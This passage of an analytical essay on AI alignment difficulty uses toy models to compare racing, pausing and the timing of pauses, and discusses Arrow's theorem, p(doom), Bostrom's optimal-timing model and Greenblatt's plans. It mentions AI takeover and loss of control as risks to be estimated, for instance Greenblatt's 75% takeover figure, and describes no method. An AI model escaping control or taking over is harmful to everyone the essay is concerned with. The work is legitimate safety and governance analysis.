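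Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions that rule circles out. One is that all the options can be placed on a line so that each metric ranks one point highest and ranks options lower the further they lie from it on either side. Such a line existed in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. The original three worlds also fit on one, in the order slow-insight, short-deadline, divisible-work. Effort ranks the world at one end highest, the deadline ranks the world at the other end highest, and technique ranks the middle one highest. When three options fit on such a line, no metric can rank the middle one last. If the slow-insight world has 24 years, each world comes last by some measure, so no such line exists.

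### Is there a better rule?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting alone. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to how scientists choose among theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had listed five criteria for a good theory, including accuracy and simplicity, and Okasha treats each criterion as a voter. Put in terms of difficulty measures, Arrow's conditions are:

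- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every measure ranks one world as easier than another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two worlds depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always decides.

When there are at least three worlds to rank, no rule that always produces a consistent order meets all four conditions.

Adding up ranks violates the condition that a comparison between two worlds must not depend on other worlds. Among the original three worlds, the short-deadline world scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and the divisible-work world scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the short-deadline world counts as easier. Now add two worlds that each need a million person-years and a level 9 technique, but have enough researchers and time for an even chance. On the deadline measure, both rank between the divisible-work world and the short-deadline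 world, so the short-deadline world falls to fourth place and its total rises to 7. The divisible-work world, still at 6, now counts as easier, although neither world has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found a similar reversal in 44 of their 57 subjects. In world history, for example, adding the less accurate Llama-2 to a list of 15 models put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

A good objection to using Arrow's theorem here is that a criterion such as simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way, whereas voters can change their minds. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, builds a toy model of science with seven theories and two criteria. Arrow's first condition would require a rule to handle more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model. The objection is even stronger for difficulty. A world's effort, technique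 and chance are fixed, and a slow-insight world with 24 years is a different world from the one with six, so the rule has to handle only one combination for any given set of worlds.

This defeats the theorem in its original form, but combining the measures is still not easy. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts the objection but replies that Arrow's result can still hold when far fewer combinations of rankings are possible. He reports a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria, one of which can rank the theories in only one way. If neither criterion has ties, acceptable rules exist, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides at least one pair. Morreau himself proves a version of the theorem that relies on variety among the alternatives. Hypothetical worlds vary widely, since one can invent a world for nearly any pattern of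 effort, technique and chance.

We can reach a similar conclusion from the circle without any theorem. Any consistent order of its three worlds either makes them all equally hard or reverses at least one of the three votes. Reversing a vote means following one measure over the other two. That can be reasonable if the difference is huge on that measure and small on the others, but rankings don't include the size of differences.

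### Using the numbers

Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that Arrow's problem can disappear if the rule uses numbers that are comparable between voters. Okasha adapts this to scientific criteria and finds that it works for some of them. Of the three difficulty measures, it works for effort and deadline, because 400 person-years is four times as many as 100 and a probability of 50% has a definite meaning. It doesn't work for technique, because levels of technique only have an order.

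If we multiply effort by level to get a difficulty score, which world comes out harder depends on how the levels are numbered. With levels numbered 1 to 10, the short-deadline world scores 400 × 3 = 1,200 and the slow-insight world scores 96 × 8 = 768, so the slow-insight world is easier. But the values could just as well double at each step, from 2 for level 1 to 1,024 for level 10. Level 3 is then worth 8 and level 8 is worth 256, so the scores become 3,200 and 24,576, and the slow-insight world is far harder. Martin's suspicion that some steps are much bigger than others is a reason to doubt the plain numbering, but it doesn't show which numbering is correct.

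Better numbers could replace Arrow's problem with one that Kuhn described. He thought that scientists could weigh the same criteria in many ways and that no single way was correct. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem may leave too many acceptable rules instead of none. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a set of worlds but disagree about which is harder because they weigh effort and time differently, and neither would be making a mistake.

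Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes grades such as "good" and "fair", which say more than a ranking but do not require exact numbers. Each criterion grades each option on one common scale, and the option's overall grade is the median. Applied to the three worlds in the circle, the method might give:

| World | Effort | Technique | Deadline | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
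| Short-deadline | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| Slow-insight, with 24 years | very easy | very hard | medium | medium |
| Divisible-work | very hard | hard | easy | hard |

Grading removes the circle, but the result depends on who assigns the grades. Someone had to judge that 100,000 person-years are as hard to supply as a level 8 theory is to find. If AI labour is cheap, a person might reasonably grade that effort as easy, and the divisible-work world would then be easy overall. The weights given to the criteria can also change the result. In Boyer-Kassem's example, Ptolemy's astronomy beats Copernicus's when the criteria count equally but loses when simplicity counts double.

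The method also ignores which grade came from which criterion. That may be acceptable for scientific theories, where a weakness in one respect can be tolerable. It is a serious defect here, because the short-deadline world is graded "easy" even though its people will probably fail to align a dangerous system before someone builds it. The low effort required does not make up for that failure.

### The chance by the deadline as a single score

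Perhaps the three measures should not have equal standing. Okasha considers a rule under which accuracy decides between theories and the other criteria only break ties, because scientists want accuracy for its own sake and value the rest as signs of it. The same argument applies to difficulty. People want alignment solved in time, and they care about labour and technique mainly because these affect whether that happens. The chance of solving alignment by the deadline already reflects labour, and also technique so far as it adds to the work. Ranking by this chance alone requires no exchange rate between technique levels and person-years, and it always produces a consistent order.

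Okasha's main objection to letting accuracy decide is that a theory that fits the data too closely will also fit their errors. Estimates of the chance are similarly sensitive to errors in the deadline. If the median and the deadline are both two years, the chance is 50%. A deadline six months earlier gives 34%, and one six months later gives 63%. Forecasts of the deadline are uncertain by much more than six months, so it would be foolish to call one world easier than another because of a few percentage points. This is a reason to ignore small differences, but not one as large as that between 16% and 84%.

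A single score has a worse fault, which is that it hides what would help. Two of the worlds above have a 16% chance of success. In the first, 200 people have one year to do 400 person-years of work that can be divided among them. In the second, a sequence of steps that takes eight years has to fit into four. Doubling the number of researchers raises the chance to 50% in the first world but leaves it at 16% in the second. A funder who saw only the two scores would have no reason to treat these worlds differently.

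People in the field have had much the same argument about "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces remarks in which Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, and that one needs the probability given each possible action. He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader of *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also thinks a single number may oversimplify, and suggests giving a probability to each of Martin's levels instead. Those probabilities would show much more about which methods a person expects to need, but not whether there is time to develop them.

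The difficulty model contains an example of Yudkowsky's complaint about identical numbers. A person who thinks the three main worlds are equally likely should put the overall chance of success at (2% + 16% + 84%)/3 = 34%. Another person, who is sure that alignment takes a median of four years and that three are left, also arrives at 34%. The second person expects a near miss, while the first thinks either success or failure is probable, depending on which world is real, and most needs to find out which one it is.

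*In partial defence of p(doom)* values the number as shorthand and as a quick way to notice a disagreement. For example, if someone who works on AI capabilities at a leading company answers below 1%, that suggests they don't know the arguments, while an answer of 80% means the conversation can move on to what someone in their position should do. But the author doesn't find the number very useful between two people who both know the basics. The chance by the deadline has similar uses and limits. It is the best of the three measures for judging how worried to be, but a poor basis for deciding what to do.

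Giving more probabilities only partly solves the problem. When a solution's value depends on when it arrives, Hoos and Stützle recommend giving a curve of the chance of finishing by each possible time. The curve would show how much a later deadline raises that chance. But it would not distinguish the short-deadline world from the divisible-work world, because both have a median of two years and the same spread. Their curves are identical even though nearly all the work in the first is serial and half the median time in the second comes from work that people can share. Telling them apart requires n, L and P as well as T, and these four numbers are few enough to give alongside the chance.

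## Racing: when speed helps and when it harms

A developer who thinks alignment is easy has an obvious reason to hurry. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare a national race with cooperation and with a worldwide moratorium. They look most favourably on the race when alignment is easy and very capable AI is less than five years away. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs:

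- Alignment is easy.
- If alignment is easy, a developer who hurries will probably still align its system.
- The main danger is then that someone worse gets there first.
- Hurrying makes that less likely.

One argument for racing is that racing is acceptable if alignment is easy, and alignment is easy. This works only if "easy" means the same thing in both premises. If it means that little labour is needed, the argument supports racing in the slow-insight world, where 96 person-years are enough but a developer in a hurry would almost certainly fail. If it means that a modest technique is enough, the argument supports racing in the short-deadline world, where developers know the method but have half the time they need to apply it. If it means a good chance of success by the deadline, the argument applies to the divisible-work world, where it is much stronger. Even there, the 84% chance of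 success assumes four years of work, and racing would leave less time.

### What racing does to the odds

Racing brings the dangerous systems nearer, but it can also bring more AI researchers. Suppose it cuts the deadline by a quarter and multiplies the researchers working on alignment by ten. (Both numbers are invented.) In the divisible-work world, a million researchers then have three years:

m = 1 + 100,000/1,000,000 = 1.1 years

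chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(3/1.1)) = Φ(1.45) = 93%

The same calculation gives very different results in the other two worlds:

| World | Deadline | Median time needed | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-deadline | 1 year → 9 months | 2 → 1.91 years | 16% → 9% |
| Divisible-work | 4 → 3 years | 2 → 1.1 years | 84% → 93% |
| Slow-insight | 6 → 4.5 years | 24 → 24 years | 2.3% → 0.8% |

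The chance depends only on the ratio of T to m, so racing helps if it shortens the work by a larger proportion than it shortens the deadline. Having ten times as many researchers cuts the time spent on divisible work by nine-tenths. That work takes up half the median time in the divisible-work world, a twentieth in the short-deadline world and none in the slow-insight world. In the short-deadline world, racing therefore does harm if it brings the deadline forward by more than about 16 days. In the divisible-work world, doubling the number of alignment researchers is enough to make up for the lost year.

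Even in the divisible-work world, which suits racing best, racing helps only if the developer gives a good part of its new labour to alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to divert time and resources away from safety research. If a race shortened the deadline and added nobody to alignment, the chance of success in that world would drop from 84% to 72%. It would also drop to 72% if no more than 100,000 researchers could work usefully at once.

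Racing might also bring researchers who think faster. In the slow-insight world, they would make up for the shorter deadline if they were available from the start and worked a third faster than the four people. But if a race brings both their arrival and the deadline forward by a year, they have the same amount of time as before, and the people who work on the theory until then have a year less.

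### A rival who may get there first

Most people who defend racing do so because they think someone else won't wait. Suppose that a careful developer can gain a year for alignment by slowing down, but that a rival then arrives first with probability q, and that the rival's system is never aligned. Write p₀ for the careful developer's chance of success without the extra year and p₁ for its chance with it. Slowing down pays if

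(1 − q) × p₁ > p₀, which means q < 1 − p₀/p₁

In the short-deadline world, the extra year doubles the deadline to two years, which is the median time needed, so p₁ is 50%. Slowing down is the better choice if q is below 1 − 0.159/0.5, or about 68%.

| World | Chance without the extra year | Chance with it | Slowing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-deadline | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| Divisible-work | 84% | 91% | 7% |
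| Slow-insight | 2.3% | 3.8% | 40% |

In the divisible-work world, a developer who will probably succeed anyway should not accept much risk from a rival to gain another year. The 40% in the slow-insight world is less useful as guidance, because the decision barely changes the chance of success. Even with no rival, the extra year adds only 1.5 percentage points, and failure remains at least 96% likely whatever the developer decides.

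*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that waiting has no value as a hedge if ruin is equally likely whoever comes first. That condition nearly holds in the slow-insight world but fails in the short-deadline world, where a year's delay triples the careful developer's chance of success.

The assumption that the rival always fails is harsh. If the rival aligns its system with probability a, slowing down pays if

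(1 − q) × p₁ + q × a > p₀, which means q < (p₁ − p₀)/(p₁ − a) when a is below p₀

Suppose the rival is half as likely to succeed as the careful developer would be without the extra year. The limits on q then rise from 68% to 81% in the short-deadline world, from 7% to 13% in the divisible-work world and from 40% to 57% in the slow-insight world. If the rival is as likely to succeed as the developer would be without the extra year, slowing down is the better choice however close the rival is, because losing to it is no more dangerous than hurrying. To justify racing on these grounds, a developer has to believe that its rival is more dangerous than it would be itself in a hurry, and two developers can easily believe this of each other.

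The rival's behaviour may also depend on what the careful developer does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. A developer that races may therefore make its rival less careful as well as less likely to win. The experiment was a simplified game, so it is poor evidence of how large this effect would be between companies or governments.

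Americans who argue for racing usually have China in mind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though they warn that talk of a race could provoke one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence on the other side, including that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has used this evidence to argue against a one-sided moratorium. The announcement is good evidence of ambition at a large Chinese company, but in the short-deadline world, racing would be justified only if a one-year delay had a better than two-in-three chance of letting such a rival arrive first.

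### How formal race models treat difficulty

Several formal models of when competitors will race make quite different assumptions about alignment. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

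Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. Information makes matters worse. If the two teams with e = 1 know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

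In this model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by going slower, but no developer in the three main worlds has that option. We can change the model so that even full precautions succeed only with probability p. This multiplies every payoff by p, so the balance between gain and loss stays the same and the teams choose the same level of precaution as before. With p at 16%, as in the short-deadline world, two teams with e = 1 still choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 92%. Because the teams cannot choose to leave the AI unbuilt, poor prospects do not make them more careful.

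Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while pausing removes that risk. C is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale) both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

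The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers and is close to the 16% chance of failure in the divisible-work world. If the chance of failure were instead 84%, as in the short-deadline world, and the speed advantage stayed the same, both states would prefer a joint pause even if losing control were no worse than losing the race. A state that raced while an equal rival paused would win 82% of the time, but would win safely only 13% of the time. If both paused, each would have a 50% chance of a safe win, or 25% if pausing made success only 50% likely. Whether a race is rational therefore depends heavily on the assumed difficulty of alignment.

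Unlike those two models, the one in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets safety improve as time passes. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model they race as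 fast as before.

Much of the benefit of going slowly comes from how Gan models safety research. Each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The rate of learning depends on the share of computing power that a company gives to safety, not on the total amount, which doubles every six months. Racing therefore cannot produce the large increase in useful alignment labour that makes it worthwhile in the divisible-work world. Gan's general equations let safety research become more productive as AI improves, but the calculation keeps its productivity constant.

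Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also make safety depend on time. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither can change. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain a safe pace but not a permanent race. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

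In this model, two kinds of "easy" have opposite effects on whether a firm should race. Low danger favours racing, but rapid progress in safety research favours waiting, because the threshold will soon catch up. A company that races because alignment research is going well may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### The case against a national race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. Racing makes sense to a government if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For that, AI would have to improve so fast that other states could not catch up, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. A rival that expected to lose would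 also have reason to attack before the system was finished, and a government that won would have dangerous power over its own citizens.

Progress that fast could also provide an enormous number of AI researchers, as in the divisible-work world. The argument about control is therefore strong if the remaining alignment work is mostly serial, but weaker if most of it can be divided among those researchers.

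One of their examples is close to the rival calculation. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds. If the 10% is replaced with the chance of failure in each of the three main worlds, the United States still builds in the divisible-work world (16%), but not in the short-deadline world (84%) or the slow-insight world (98%).

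Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid this choice. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects the other to hold back with probability t gets 10t on average by holding back, and 2t + (1 − t) by racing. It should hold back if t is above one in nine, or about 11%.

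Such a low level of trust is enough in this example because racing is so bad. Suppose instead that alignment had a good chance of success even in a race, so that a lone racer got 9 and two racers got 5 each. A state would then need to be 83% confident that the other would hold back. Agreements to hold back are therefore harder to sustain in a world like the divisible-work one, where racing is least dangerous.

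### When racing is the better choice

A careful developer's restraint may achieve little if everyone else carries on. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think the case for a national race is strongest if hostile governments won't keep agreements and if AI helps attackers much more than defenders. A single project could keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation. It could also do as much alignment work as it wanted, without relying on regulators to enforce good practice at many companies. They also acknowledge that an arms race is hard to reverse, that the project would be under pressure to neglect safety, and that if its system were misaligned there might be no alternative to fall back on.

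They stop recommending a race when alignment needs level 8 methods or above and the deadline is under ten years, calling this a "suicide race" because it makes no difference who wins. They see more reason for a moratorium when deadlines are extremely short, even if alignment is easy, which is sensible in that case. But their comparison sorts cases by technique and deadline and leaves out how much of the work can be divided. A level 6 world with four years left and two years of purely serial work has the same 84% chance as the divisible-work world, but racing would lower it to 72% in the serial world and raise it to 93% in the divisible one.

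Racing could also create a lead that the winner later uses to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead during the most dangerous period. A long enough lead makes q close to zero, and slowing down is then worthwhile in all three worlds. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, and that the winning government might not care enough about alignment to slow down. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival is less likely to attack if it thinks it can win, but the race would then be too close to leave a margin for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question the value of winning, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

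In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin gives a good reason to care who wins the race. He argues that the danger of people misusing an aligned AI does not depend on how hard it was to align. Misuse is therefore a larger share of the total problem when alignment is easier, so easy cases call for more work on misuse and geopolitics.

This is right if "easy" refers to the chance of success by the deadline, but Martin's scale sorts worlds by technique. Suppose people misuse an aligned system disastrously 20% of the time. Misuse then causes about half of all disasters in the divisible-work world, which is at level 6, and only about 4% in the short-deadline world, which is at level 3. Someone who went by level would move resources from alignment to preventing misuse in the short-deadline world, where nearly all the danger comes from unfinished alignment work.

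Suppose an outcome is good only if the system is aligned and its owner is trustworthy. In the short-deadline world, racing lowers the chance of alignment from 16% to 9%, so to break even it has to raise the chance of a trustworthy winner by about four-fifths, for instance from 50% to 89%. In the slow-insight world, it would have to nearly triple that chance. In the divisible-work world, racing improves the odds of alignment, so it would still break even if the chance of a trustworthy winner fell from 50% to 45%.

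## Pausing: whether, when and for how long

If a pause belongs wherever alignment is hardest, the three measures disagree about where that is. By required effort it is the divisible-work world, and by the other two measures it is the slow-insight world. The short-deadline world is not the hardest by any measure, yet a short pause does the most good there:

| Extra years | Short-deadline | Divisible-work | Slow-insight |
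|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 4% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 22% |
| 18 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 42 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

These figures assume that the same researchers keep working on alignment throughout the pause and that no rival builds the dangerous systems in the meantime.

An extra year is worth more when the deadline is short, because it adds proportionally more time. It doubles the time available in the short-deadline world but adds only a quarter in the divisible-work world and a sixth in the slow-insight world.

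If someone considers the three worlds equally likely, one extra year raises the overall chance from 34% to 48%. About four-fifths of that gain comes from the short-deadline world. Eight extra years would raise the chance to 73%, and 18 to 83%, with nearly all the gain after the eighth year coming from the slow-insight world. The reasons for a first year of pause are therefore quite different from the reasons for a tenth.

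### Before or after the AI researchers arrive

In the divisible-work world, the date of a pause matters more than its length. Suppose the pause begins before the 100,000 AI researchers exist, while 1,000 people work on alignment. In eight years they do 8,000 of the 100,000 person-years. Development then resumes, with four years to go, and AI researchers do the rest:

m = 1 + 92,000/100,000 = 1.92 years

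chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(4/1.92)) = 86%

If the eight-year pause begins once the AI researchers exist, they work throughout it. The deadline becomes 12 years, the median stays at two years, and the chance is 99.5%. A one-year pause with the AI researchers helps as much as a 40-year pause without them. If development stopped for good at the earlier stage, the 1,000 people would need a median of 1 + 100,000/1,000 = 101 years.

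In the slow-insight world, the date of a pause matters only if AI can do some of the thinking faster than people. Suppose AI researchers four times as fast as people take over the theory for the last two of the six years. A pause before they arrive would then have to last 12 years to give even odds, but a pause afterwards would have to last only three.

Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt also favour a late pause, in a roadmap for a responsible company whose rivals are one to 12 months behind. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they would normally have the company keep making its AI more capable until it can take over both AI research and safety research. The company would then stop and spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. At that stage, AI speeds up safety work the most and researchers have more powerful systems to study. The company would save part of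 its lead so that the AI systems that take over the research don't have to rush either.

This timing makes sense only if the danger is fairly low until then. If the company might lose control of its systems sooner, it may be better to pause sooner, though Larsen and Greenblatt would accept some of that risk to have more time at the later stage. A company with a large lead could pause at both stages. If a rival advances mainly by stealing models and algorithms, the company can slow down early and keep almost all of its lead, because the rival slows down too.

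Larsen and Greenblatt think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, because a few months is too little time. In the short-deadline world, a month would raise the chance of success from 16% to 19%, and the full 12 months would raise it to 50%.

The usefulness of a pause also depends on what it forbids. In the short-deadline world, each round of repairs involves retraining a model, so a ban on all large training runs would stop the repairs as well as the race. After a year of such a ban, the team would still need a median of nearly two years to finish and would have only one year left. A useful pause in that world would have to stop companies from building more capable systems while letting them retrain the ones they have.

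### What waiting costs people alive now

So far these calculations have left out the harm that waiting could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

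His basic model has four quantities:

- h₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, so that people have 40 years left on average.
- h₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, which is about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today.
- R is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

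If the launch comes after t years, the average person alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−h₀t))/h₀ + e^(−h₀t) × (1 − Re^(−rt))/h₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live after it, which only those who survive both the wait and the launch receive. The sum is greatest at

t = (1/r) × ln(R(h₀ + r)/(h₀ − h₁))

or at zero if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

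| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With an initial risk of 50%, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is down to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, and further waiting can reduce it only slightly. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest delays, because safety research then lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the ordinary deaths during the wait, but takes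 years to make a launch reasonably safe.

The formula also implies a level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (h₀ − h₁)/(h₀ + r), which does not depend on the initial risk. With progress of 10% a year it is 19%, and with 50% a year it is 3%. Many people would be appalled by a plan to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone. The level can be that high because Bostrom assumes a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If the only choice were between launching now and never, a 97% risk would be acceptable, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than the 40 years people would have without a launch. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in that choice would be 33%.

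The results for slow progress are also sensitive to how future years are valued. When Bostrom values each future year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. For a risk that falls by half each year, the best delay stays at 3.9 years.

### Rushing to the harbour

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research change over time. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system and use it in their work, so the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months and then 25% for another year. After that the easy gains are gone, and the rate drops to 5% and eventually 2%. This version also discounts the future and gives each further year of a very long life less value. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause begins when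 AGI exists and lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two fast phases.

If people could also choose how quickly to develop AGI, their best option in this scenario would be to build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than originally scheduled. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that development before AGI may be hard to speed up or slow down by much, but company leaders or governments may be able to pause once AGI is built.

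The motto suits the divisible-work world, where work done before the AI researchers arrive adds so little. In the slow-insight world, if people still had to do the thinking, following the motto would leave four theorists with 2.3 years instead of the six they expected, and their chance of success would fall from 2% to below 0.1%. Bostrom's model does not include serial work, only a rate of progress that depends on the stage of development. Anyone who follows the motto assumes that the decisive research cannot usefully begin until late.

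A fixed pause is also cruder than one whose length depends on evidence. Bostrom models the evidence-based kind with tests that a system fails with probability equal to its actual risk, so dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. Decision-makers begin without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increase the risk.

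Such tests would be very useful in the short-deadline world. But in a level 6 world, a system could pass every behavioural test and remain just as dangerous, so a policy of launching after enough passes would end the pause too soon.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive now, although much of his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He leaves future generations for later work and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risk, finds this infuriating. He thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the conclusions mere calculations, because Bostrom chose which calculations to publish first.

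The omission changes the answer a great deal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against other dangers to humanity instead of against individual deaths. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Both approaches can be tried on the three main worlds. Suppose that failure kills everyone, that an aligned superintelligence ends all other dangers of extinction, and that those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, which is an invented figure. In each case, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly gain in the chance of success no longer makes up for what people lose by waiting:

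| World | Best delay for people alive now | Chance of success then | Best delay for humanity's survival | Chance of success then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-deadline | 5 years | 95% | 12 years | 99.7% |
| Divisible-work | 2 years | 95% | 9 years | 99.7% |
| Slow-insight | 27 years | 67% | 86 years | 97% |

Even a planner who cares only about people alive today should pause in all three worlds, for 27 years in the worst. Caring about future generations too lengthens the pause by about seven years in the first two worlds and by nearly 60 in the third, where alignment needs slow insight, so the moral disagreement matters most there.

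Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live, rather than what they want. He expects that most people would refuse to take even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Nobody has surveyed people on this, but his guess is plausible. People who refused would want longer delays than Bostrom calculates.

Finally, Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of an early launch could answer that nobody asked the people who would die during a delay either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from launching early, and a majority could outvote them. Still, people can end a delay whenever they change their minds but cannot undo a failed launch,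 which is a good reason to ask for more consent to a launch than to a pause.

### Ten years, or a few months

Ryan Greenblatt has put numbers on several levels of effort. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes them according to how much political will each one needs:

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
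| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little computing power | almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. The formula for the chance of solving alignment by the deadline can produce a similar drop. If alignment takes a median of 4.6 years and 2.9 years are left, the probability of failure is 75%, and ten extra years lower it to 7%. The comparison is rough because Plan A also involves far more investment in safety and a slower, more controlled increase in AI's abilities, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

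Greenblatt's low estimate of the risk under Plan A suggests that he considers the slow-insight world unlikely, at least without faster researchers, because ten extra years there would still leave a 72% chance of failure. In the short-deadline world, a company that spent a lead of two to nine months on safety would raise its chance of success from 16% to between 22% and 42%. That is a large gain for a few months, and Greenblatt recommends working mainly towards Plans C and D even though Plan A is much safer.

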